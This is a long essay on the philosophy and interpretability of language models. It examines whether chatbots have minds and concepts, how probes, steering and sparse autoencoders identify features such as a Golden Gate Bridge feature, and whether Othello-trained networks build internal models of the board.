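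Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the bolder claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from the observation that it understands and answers questions. If it reliably answers questions on a topic, they argue, it knows things about the topic and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, they say, and actions come with intentions and goals. On their argument, anyone who accepts the first observation should accept that ChatGPT has a whole mind.

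Most of the dispute is about that observation. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are excellent at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put the success rate well over 99%. ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, fooled people only briefly. But this record comes almost entirely from people, animals and objects such as refrigerators, so it is weak evidence of how well we judge a machine that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Cappelen and Dever reply that we also attribute thoughts to strange creatures in fiction. That shows we are willing to attribute thoughts to them, but it doesn't test whether we are accurate, because the author decides which characters have minds.

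Murray Shanahan warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that everyday language can mislead us about these models. Saying that a phone "thinks" we are in the car park is harmless, because nobody takes it seriously. But language models behave very much like people and are built very differently, so Shanahan thinks we should look at how they work before we describe them in such words. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human.

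Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they argue, much as Millière and Buckner do about the redescription fallacy, that a simple description of a mechanism doesn't rule out a richer one. They imagine a mathematician who constructs proofs by making marks on a blackboard, adjusting each one according to how colleagues reacted to the last. If this method reliably yields lemmas and theorems, they say, it is a way of doing mathematics. Similarly, recalling roughly what plans look like could be a way of planning.

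Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a model can settle whether it reasons. Suppose a speaker forms sentences with rough shortcuts, but has trained those shortcuts by checking them against the rules of grammar. Someone who examined the speaker's brain during a conversation would find only the shortcuts, yet Cappelen and Dever would say the speaker was following the rules. The appearance of an internal pattern is also weak evidence of what it represents. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought of Aristotle, that would not mean you were thinking about Argentina.

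The Argentina example is a fair reason not to label features by what they look like, but interventions provide better evidence of what a feature represents. If the pattern represented Argentina, changing it should change what you say about Argentina. The speaker example is harder to answer. It suggests that a network made of heuristics might still count as following a rule if the rule had shaped the heuristics and set the standard for correcting them.

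### The lookup table again

Taken literally, Dennett's statement seems to imply that Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table, has beliefs. An interpretationist could accept this result. Pelczar comes close in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a mind, whatever internal structure supports it. Unless "architecture" means more than giving the right outputs, this view seems to grant Block's machine a mind.

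Cappelen and Dever answer differently, because they are not strictly interpretationists. They treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, although he might be innocent. Similarly, they argue, the mere possibility of a mindless machine that talks well doesn't undermine our evidence that ChatGPT understands us.

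This is a good reply to the mere possibility of such a machine. But we would change our minds about Jones if we learned that he had picked up the knife after the murder, and we should do the same about a chatbot if we found a giant table inside it. Facts about the mechanism therefore matter, at least when they undermine the evidence from behaviour. Cappelen and Dever accept that a sceptic could win by identifying some crucial feature that language models lack. This is in tension with their claim that the answers to their questions don't depend on ChatGPT's inner workings.

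Language models are not lookup tables, so the lookup-table objection doesn't show that they lack understanding. An interpretationist who denies that a lookup table understands still has to explain why. One plausible answer is that the table stores every reply separately. If somebody changed its reply to one question about Paris, its replies to all the others would stay the same. A system that understood the questions would use the same information about Paris to answer many of them, so a single change to that information would alter many answers. Researchers can test whether a language model works this way by changing its activations.

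## What counts as a concept in a network

Before researchers can change what a model represents about Paris, they have to find the activations that hold this information. They also need a reason to say that those activations are about Paris and not, say, capital cities in general. Claims about internal models also depend on identifying what activations represent, because a network can't have a model of a game board or a sum unless some of its internal states stand for squares or digits.

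According to Millière and Buckner, many theories of representation include two of the conditions that Goldstein and Levinstein collect. The state must carry information about what it stands for, and the system must use that information. A third condition is that the state can be wrong.

### The keys to the cabinet

A language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", because the verb has to agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. A network that matched each verb to the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong, although it would handle many ordinary sentences correctly.

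To test the first condition, researchers train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones and try it on new sentences. If the subject is always the nearest noun, a probe that reads the number of the nearest noun instead will score perfectly, and researchers won't be able to tell. A high score on sentences like the one about the keys shows that the activations contain the number of the subject itself.

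Testing the second condition requires an intervention. Lasri and colleagues, for example, erased the information about number, and the model's agreement got worse. A more exact test would be to push the activations for "The keys to the cabinet" to the singular side of the probe without changing anything else. The model should then prefer "is" to "are". This would be stronger evidence than a general drop in accuracy, since many kinds of damage lower accuracy but few produce one particular wrong answer.

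The test for error applies when a model makes a mistake, such as continuing "The key to the cabinets" with "are". The model may have represented the subject as plural, or it may have represented the subject correctly and gone wrong later. Millière and Buckner suggest checking the probe's output. If it is "plural", researchers can shift the activations towards "singular" and see whether the verb changes to "is". If it does, the wrong verb probably came from a wrong representation. Millière and Buckner propose this method but don't report a result.

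### What makes a state wrong

The state in this example may not be wrong about anything. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a frog that enters a certain brain state when it sees a fly, and occasionally when it sees a bee. The frog seems to mistake the bee for a fly, but if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is always right. Similarly, the network's "plural" state might represent "plural subject, or singular subject with a plural noun nearby", in which case it was correct for "The key to the cabinets".

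The usual solution appeals to the function a state gets from its history of selection, which training can supply. Verbs agree with their subjects in most of the training text, so when the state tracks the subject, the model gives a higher probability to the verb that follows, and training strengthens the connections responsible. When the state tracks a nearby noun instead, the model does badly on sentences where the two nouns differ in number, and training weakens the connections that caused the error. The state therefore exists in its present form because it carried information about subjects. If "cabinets" then switches it to plural, it is failing to do what training selected it for.

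People also make this mistake, so the training text sometimes contains "the key to the cabinets are". If writers made it in 2% of such sentences, a perfect predictor would give the plural verb a probability of about 2%. Strictly speaking, training selects for matching what people write, including their mistakes. This matters little for grammar, because people mostly get their verbs right, but it matters more for facts that people often get wrong in the same way.

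Some philosophers set a weaker standard. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* mentions one view on which a state counts as a concept if other people can judge its use as correct or incorrect. Language models easily meet this standard, but thermometers do too.

### The function of the whole system

Other philosophers set a stricter requirement. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2021 that what a state can represent depends on the function of the whole system. GPT-3's function was to continue text, so Butlin argued that it needed to represent words such as "skin" and "rash" and the ways they combine, but not skin or rashes themselves. He concluded that it lacked the concepts it would have needed to understand English.

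GPT-3 could answer 64% of the questions in one trivia test without any supporting text. Butlin thought this showed only that GPT-3 represented which sentences are common, not that it represented facts about the world. For example, it could name the king before John if it represented that people often write "John succeeded Richard I". The fact that people can use GPT-3 to answer trivia questions doesn't show that it represented facts either. They found this use after training, so it played no part in shaping the network's states.

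A chatbot for medical advice would be different, because its function would be to find out what is wrong with the user. Its advice would succeed or fail depending on whether the user really had a rash, so its states could represent rashes. Butlin argued that it wouldn't need to have seen a rash, because it could share our concept by using the word as we do and accepting correction from experts.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a network represents only text because its function is to predict text. As Goldstein and Levinstein argue, a network can track the world in order to predict what people write about it. Common sentences also can't explain why a network correctly answers a sum that nobody has written down before, though Butlin could reply that the network represents only how numerals combine.

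The argument doesn't exclude current chatbots, since developers reward them for accurate answers and working programs. Millière and Buckner also point out that if training history is what matters, having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world.

### Free recombination

Few people would say that a network with the "plural" state has the concept of a plural, even if the state passes every test so far, because it may do nothing except help to choose verbs. Similarly, English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds even if they have never thought about either one.

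The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in 1982. Under this constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, anyone who can think that the bridge is orange and the sky is grey can also think that the bridge is grey and the sky is orange. On this view, a concept is a part of a thought that a thinker can freely recombine with others.

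If the features "orange", "grey", "bridge" and "sky" are all active in a network at once, that alone doesn't determine which colour goes with which object. Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism, found by Feng and Steinhardt, that language models use to solve this problem in some simple tasks. The activations for an object and for its attribute include matching labels, and the model uses these labels to pair them up.

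In tests on artificial languages, transformers were nearly perfect at putting known words into new places in familiar structures, such as using a noun as an object after training that showed it only as a subject. This is close to what Evans required. They did much worse on new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Researchers later traced some of these failures to accidental regularities in the test materials, and removing the regularities significantly improved the performance of the same kind of network.

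The constraint has a weak version and a strong one. An animal that could represent a blue fruit only when it saw one, and could not draw any conclusion from it, would meet only the weak version. According to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a thinker satisfies the constraint more fully if it can form new combinations without such a prompt and use them. The results on labels and artificial languages are mostly evidence that networks meet the weak version.

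In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present evidence that a language model can report, bring up on request and reason flexibly with only a small part of what it represents, while most of its processing runs automatically. If concepts are the elements of deliberate thought, as in the strong version, only the representations in this small part would qualify.

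In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea says that "concept" is a theoretical term that can be defined in several ways. A minimal definition might require only general-purpose combination, and would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. A more demanding one might also require working memory, control over attention and the ability to call on special-purpose systems, such as a mental map of a place. Shea recommends saying which of these abilities we mean and what they explain. This is good advice, because a network might have concepts in a sense that explains how it answers new questions, but not in the sense that explains how people plan a journey.

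### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate for a concept in a language model is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Templeton and colleagues found it, along with millions of other features, using a sparse autoencoder. *Mechanistic Indicators* discusses three tests they carried out.

The first test was for sensitivity, or whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to text about it in several languages. Some features respond to inputs that differ even more. In another study, a feature for eyes was active on the colon in a smiley face and on lines of code that draw eyes.

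Templeton and colleagues also tested for specificity, because sensitivity alone can't distinguish a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge from one for bridges or landmarks in general. The feature could respond weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, but it activated most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present.

The third test was steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen strength and observing the output. When researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables.

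The first two tests are good evidence that the feature carries information about the bridge. The third shows that the feature can control the output, but not necessarily that it does so at normal strength. In *Mechanistic Indicators*, Beckmann and Queloz discuss a stricter version of the use condition, which requires a state to also help explain why the system succeeds at its task. One could test this by switching the feature off and seeing whether Claude could still name the orange bridge in San Francisco.

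Another reason to be careful about steering comes from *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026). Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers to add to a model's activations, that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steered for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated one. These vectors may be unusual, since he trained them to behave this way. But they show that we can't always infer what a direction means at normal strength from what it does at ten times that strength.

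Beckmann and Queloz suggest that Claude's claim to be a bridge resembles misapplying a concept. The claim is false, but researchers caused it by forcing the feature on. Stronger evidence of misapplication would be the feature becoming active on its own while Claude answered a question about a different bridge, and the answer becoming correct when the feature was turned down.

The steered answer does give some support for recombination. It combined the bridge with a first-person description, a combination that is presumably rare in the training text. Claude 3 Sonnet was also a chatbot whose training went beyond text prediction, so Butlin's argument about GPT-3 doesn't directly apply to it.

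### When a feature is active on the wrong things

Specificity is a matter of degree, and high percentages can make a feature seem more specific than it is. Suppose researchers run a model on 10,000 passages, of which 100 are about the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature is active on 95 of those 100 and on 50 of the other 9,900. It is therefore active on 95% of the passages about the bridge and inactive on 99.5% of the rest, but only 95 of the 145 passages that activate it, or 66%, are about the bridge.

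The figure would be much lower in ordinary text, where the bridge comes up less often. If one passage in 100,000 were about the bridge, the same rates would produce more than 500 false activations for every correct one.

Whether the feature represents the bridge depends partly on what the 50 other passages are about. If they have nothing in common, the feature may be a useful but noisy detector. But suppose they are all about the Bay Bridge, which is also in San Francisco, and the sample contains 60 passages about that bridge and none about both bridges.

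| Possible concept | Passages about it | Active on | Misses | Active on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 100 | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| Either of the two bridges | 160 | 145 | 15 | 0 |

The second description fits better overall, with 15 mistakes instead of 55. But this doesn't settle what the feature represents, because a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could often activate on the Bay Bridge by mistake. If the model did equally badly on questions about both bridges with the feature switched off, we would have reason to think it uses the feature for both.

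The result also depends on how strong an activation has to be before it counts. If the researchers ignored weak activations, the same feature might count as active on 80 of the 100 passages about the bridge and on only two others. It would miss more of the passages about the bridge, but 98% of its activations would be correct.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, distinguish three things that people could mean when they say a feature has learned a concept. They treat the concept as a set C of inputs and compare it with θ, the set of inputs on which the feature is active. (θ can also be the set on which several chosen features are all active.)

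Under their definitions, the feature *detects* the concept if θ includes all of C, apart from cases with zero probability. This allows false activations, so a feature that is always active detects every concept. The feature *separates* the concept if θ and C match exactly on the data under study. It *approximates* the concept if they match closely across the whole space of possible activations, including regions with no data.

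The feature in the example doesn't strictly detect the Golden Gate Bridge, since it misses five passages. We can measure how far it is from separating the bridge by the share of passages on which the feature and the concept disagree:

(5 + 50) / 10,000 = 0.55%

A feature that was never active would have an error rate of only 1%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 true cases. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a rare concept.

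The difference between separation and approximation matters when a model is given something new. If the sample had contained no passages about the Bay Bridge, the feature would have nearly separated the Golden Gate Bridge from everything else. Its response to the Bay Bridge would have shown up only when somebody later asked about that bridge.

Treating concepts as sets makes these differences measurable, but it leaves out part of what we normally mean by a concept. "The even prime number" and "half of four" apply to the same number, but a person could understand one without the other. The definition also brings back the problem of the frog. The set of inputs that activate a feature is a concept under this definition, so every feature matches some concept perfectly. A feature can be wrong only by comparison with a set that people have chosen. Zhang and colleagues accept something close to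 this when they say that whether a neuron mixes several concepts depends on the human vocabulary we use to describe it.

### A truth probe that ignores "not"

It is harder to find where a network represents truth than where it represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements.

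A probe that ignores the word "not" can score far below chance on negated statements. Suppose it classifies 90% of ordinary statements correctly, including "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Spain" as false. It will then also classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Spain" as false. Negation reverses the right answers but not the probe's, so its accuracy on the negated statements is 10%. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had apparently learned something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

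The probes failed here, but the models may still represent truth in some way that the probes did not detect. The failure shows why researchers need to test a probe on cases where the property does not coincide with the features that usually accompany it. The example of the keys and the cabinet is such a case for grammatical number, and negation is one for truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate, and it should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true. The same method should be able to read it across different subjects, and the model should use it. Coherence is important because a concept of truth has to interact correctly with "not". A feature that didn't do this could still be a good indicator of reliable sentences without being a concept of truth.

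### Neurons or directions

The candidates for concepts so far have been features, but researchers disagree about what form a feature takes. The simplest possibility is that each feature is a single neuron, one of the small arithmetic units that make up a network. Early research on image networks seemed to rule this out. For example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores them as overlapping directions. A direction is a particular pattern across many neurons, and a feature is strong when the activations extend far in its direction. Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. If two directions are 80 degrees apart, a feature with a strength of 10 adds about 1.7 to the reading for the other one, since 10 × cos 80° ≈ 1.7. Costa and Tolooshams (2026)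 point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that interference also depends on how often both features are active together and how strongly. Features that rarely occur in the same text can therefore overlap with little interference. On this view, a single neuron contributes to many features, and researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate them.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the evidence for this picture was misread. He studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. He estimates that about 90% of these units have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

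Cammarata thinks many neurons that appear to mix unrelated things developed step by step during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The two bridges raise the same difficulty.

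A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested short written descriptions of what neurons do. A second model, given only the description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but the comparison passages were random text, and a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about the Bay Bridge. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

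A neuron can look more coherent if we consider what it does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found one that promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in unrelated text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

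The "John" neuron could plausibly represent a name, but it is a poor candidate for the concept of either man or program because it groups them only by their shared name. Butlin's distinction between representing a word and representing a thing is useful here, whether or not it applies to whole language models.

A model's behaviour may be hard to explain even if each of its neurons is easy to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of one prediction would therefore involve many more neurons in the larger model. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact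 wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

Neurons and directions might each be the right unit in different places. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary there, and that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. This would fit the finding by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons inside the layers give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Evidence for readable neurons therefore need not be evidence against directions elsewhere, though Linsefors's view is still partly an expectation.

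### Curved surfaces

Some concepts may not correspond to a single neuron or direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, represents concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. The activations for the days of the week form a ring, and those for colours form a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Nearby points have similar meanings. Moving the activations gradually from one value to the next changed the model's outputs smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

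A simplified ring shows why a single direction is not enough. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the halfway point along the circle from Monday to Thursday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. But the halfway point on a straight line between them lies near the centre, at only 22% of the radius, where there is no day. Steering the network from Monday to Thursday in a straight line may therefore push it into a state it never normally enters.

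Zhang and colleagues prove a related limit for a common type of sparse autoencoder. Each of its features divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, so features that are all active everywhere on a ring must also be active in the middle of it. If something else lies in the middle, no group of such features can separate it from the ring. The network could therefore have a good representation of the days of the week, arranged in a ring, that the autoencoder can't isolate.

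Curved shapes may also help explain why sparse autoencoders are unstable. Costa and Tolooshams cite several studies in which autoencoders learned different features from one training run to the next. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a surface can be divided up in many equally good ways. One autoencoder might learn a feature that covers Monday and Tuesday, while another learns one that covers Tuesday and Wednesday. Both could reconstruct the ring accurately, and their features would differ even though the network's representation was the same.

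This explanation is plausible for days, colours and temperatures, but it is less clear how it would apply to the Golden Gate Bridge, which isn't obviously a point on any scale. Researchers can't assume that a feature is one of the network's own units unless they find it repeatedly or confirm it by another method. This is easier with board games, because researchers know in advance which squares and pieces to look for and can train a probe for each one without relying on an autoencoder's list of features.

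## Whether networks trained on game moves model the board

Othello is the game researchers have studied most closely in this way. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

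In Othello, a disc never leaves its square but can change colour many times. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but finding the current colour of each disc requires working out which discs each move flipped.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues started this line of research in 2022. Toshniwal and colleagues had already shown that networks trained on lists of chess moves mostly predict legal moves, but they had not examined whether the networks represented the board internally.

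Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves are allowed but not which are good. Each of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc had its own token. Nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board. The network's top choice was illegal 93% of the time before training and almost never afterwards. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On test games it had never seen, its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

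They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A probe with a small hidden layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, got only 1.7% wrong using activations from the network's best layer.

This left room for doubt, because a flexible probe might compute the board itself from information about the moves. Li and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves, and it got about 26% of squares wrong. The probe evidently couldn't compute the whole board on its own, though it might still have done part of the computation.

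Editing the network's activations gave better evidence. The researchers chose a position and a square, then adjusted the activations until the probe classified that square differently. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because otherwise the network partly restored the original board from the information that remained. Finally, they took as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the edited board and compared the two sets. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. Each illegal move counts as two errors because it also takes the place of a legal one, so 0.12 errors means about one illegal move in every 17 positions.

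They also tried boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have found the right answers by recalling a game in which such a board came up.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the doubt about the probes. They found that a linear probe can read the board almost perfectly if it classifies each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, because the network's activations encode this directly, rather than whether the disc is black or white.

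A little algebra explains why the original linear probes failed. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

c = m × s

A linear probe can add multiples of m and s but can't multiply them together, so it can identify empty squares but can do no better than chance on the colour of a piece. Averaged over a game, about half of the squares are empty, so the probe should be right about 50% + ½ × 50% = 75% of the time. Nanda and colleagues found almost exactly this accuracy.

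| Probe | Squares right, best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The new coding also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in every layer:

x′ = x + βp

Here x stands for the activations, p for the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, and β for the strength of the change. The edit produced 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without it. Erasing a disc produced only 0.02 errors. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the linear probe works even in an Othello network with a single layer.

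Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can miss a representation by looking for their own categories. Researchers who try enough codings may also find one that a probe can read but that the network doesn't use in its predictions. The edits are evidence against this for "mine" and "yours", because adding those directions should not have produced the right moves for the new board if the network didn't use them.

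### Applying the formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the first experiment, later wrote the formal definition of an internal model, g(f(α(w))) = φ(w). In Othello, w is the state of the game, α(w) is the list of moves, and f is the part of the network that turns the moves into activations. The linear probe is g, and φ(w) describes each square as mine, yours or empty. Othello also shows how the definition's extra conditions exclude trivial cases.

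One condition for crediting a network with a model is that no equally simple function can recover the model from the input. The network's representation of empty squares fails this condition, because a square outside the centre is occupied if its token appears in the list of moves, and a linear function can check that. Its representation of which player holds each occupied square meets the condition, because ownership depends on the order of the moves and on the surrounding discs.

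The output must also not be enough to work out the board. The Othello network meets this condition because it only gives probabilities for the next move, and many different boards allow the same moves.

A further equation describes what it means for the network to use the model. Let z be the activations, f₂ the rest of the network, and h a function that picks out one aspect of the output, here the moves that the network treats as legal. Let φ₂ be the rule that determines the legal moves from the board. The network uses its model of the board if

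h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

In words, running the rest of the network on the activations must give the same moves as reading the board from them and applying the rules of Othello. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing this on activations that no real input produces. Editing the activations to represent unreachable boards provided such a test.

A model is causally complete if it determines everything about the output. An Othello network trained on random games could in principle have such a model of the board, since its best policy is to give every legal move the same probability. But Nanda and colleagues found that the board doesn't explain everything this network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board. This was still true when they checked only the squares that made each move legal.

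Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so a method that needs less computation could be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same job, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it using the board.

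### A board built from local rules

These experiments show that the network represents the board internally, but not how it computes that representation. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that the network uses many narrow rules, each for a small part of the board.

One neuron, for example, becomes active if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning that they belong to the player who has just moved. This is often right, because a disc on A4 often traps the discs beside it. But the rule doesn't take into account who held those squares, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It also applies only to those squares, so the same arrangement elsewhere on the board needs a different neuron.

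The researchers found something similar in the next stage, where the network uses the board to choose legal moves. The rule for legal moves fits in one sentence, but writing it out for every square, direction and length of line gives 1,036 patterns, or 15 to 18 for each square. In three of the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that each detected a few of the patterns that make one particular move legal. Together, these neurons detected about three-quarters of all the patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

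Lin and colleagues concluded that the network had probably learned a "bag of independent heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. In layer 5, short trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

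They also tested individual rules. For example, if they switch off the neurons that detect a diagonal line that makes H3 a legal move, the probability of H3 should fall, but much less in positions where a different line makes H3 legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability fell to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.8% of the comparison cases. The difference is large, but the probability stayed above that threshold in most targeted cases, so the network must have other ways of finding the move. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar on circuits that track changes of ownership across the whole board, which don't fit this picture of local rules.

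### Do local rules add up to a model?

A network that computes the board state with a bag of heuristics can still have an internal model of the board. The definition concerns what information the activations contain and how the rest of the network uses it, not how the network computed it.

Together, the edits and the decision trees suggest that some local rules help to construct a shared board and others read from it, rather than leading straight from the moves played to the next legal moves with no board in between. The trees describe the later neurons in terms of who holds which squares. They worked about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the board that probes read from the activations instead of the true board.

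Readers who replied to Lin and colleagues' post also questioned whether the network could have used anything more like an algorithm. A person following a game updates the board after each move, up to 60 times. The network has only eight layers, and its early layers cannot use the board that later layers worked out for the previous move. It therefore has to check many possibilities at once and combine partial results. One reader compared this with a standard circuit for adding binary numbers in parallel, where each part performs a simple logical operation that nobody would recognise as addition on its own.

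This is a good reason not to conclude that a network lacks a general method just from how its single neurons look. The rule for legal moves on this board amounts to the 1,036 patterns, so a network that checked all of them correctly would follow the rule exactly.

But it matters how the network acquired them. Someone who has learned the rule can apply it anywhere on the board, or on a larger board. A network that learns each pattern separately may get a rare one wrong while handling its mirror image correctly. Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining illegal moves may come from such gaps. A useful test, proposed by the reader who brought up addition, is whether a short description could generate the whole list of local rules. If it could, the network would have an algorithm, carried out through many local rules. The neuron for A4 gives some reason to doubt this, since its rule doesn't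 extend to other squares.

The network's representation of the board therefore counts as an internal model, but a network could have one without having learned the general rules of Othello. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately left the effects of actions out of their definition, so a network can meet it by representing each position, even if its method of getting from one position to the next is patchy.

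### Two games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules of Othello to see how this affected the way networks represent the board. They trained networks on two games at once, with 20 million examples of each and no labels showing which game a list of moves came from. One game was usually ordinary Othello. The other was a variant, such as one in which only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour, or one in which trapped discs are removed.

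The networks learned both games almost perfectly and mostly used the same representation for both. Editing a board from one game worked nearly as well with the other game's probe as with the matching one.

The same moves can produce different boards in the two games. In the version where only the end discs change colour, a game can go on for many moves before it becomes clear which rules apply. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles this ambiguity to a small circuit in layers 4 and 5. The circuit is most active for squares where the two sets of rules give different results, and it steers the later layers towards one game or the other. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello normally received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. By adjusting the circuit, the researchers could raise this share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

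The version with disappearing discs gave a different result. Of 20 million random games, only about 19 are still legal under both its rules and those of ordinary Othello after ten moves. When the researchers gave the network longer sequences that were legal under both, a probe could read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the other board with only 67%. Both boards were possible, but the second was so unlikely that keeping track of it would have barely improved the network's predictions during training.

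In a third version, the researchers kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The directions for the two boards were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of one set, the similarity was 0.98, whereas random directions reach only 0.68 even with the best possible rotation. The network had learned the same arrangement of directions under both sets of labels. The low similarity before rotation points more to two copies of that arrangement than to a single board used for both games.

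### Illegal moves

A network that represents each position might still not follow the rules reliably from move to move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied this in *From States to Dynamics*, using the original kind of Othello network. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: one to an occupied square, one that traps no discs, and one that is legal only for the opponent.

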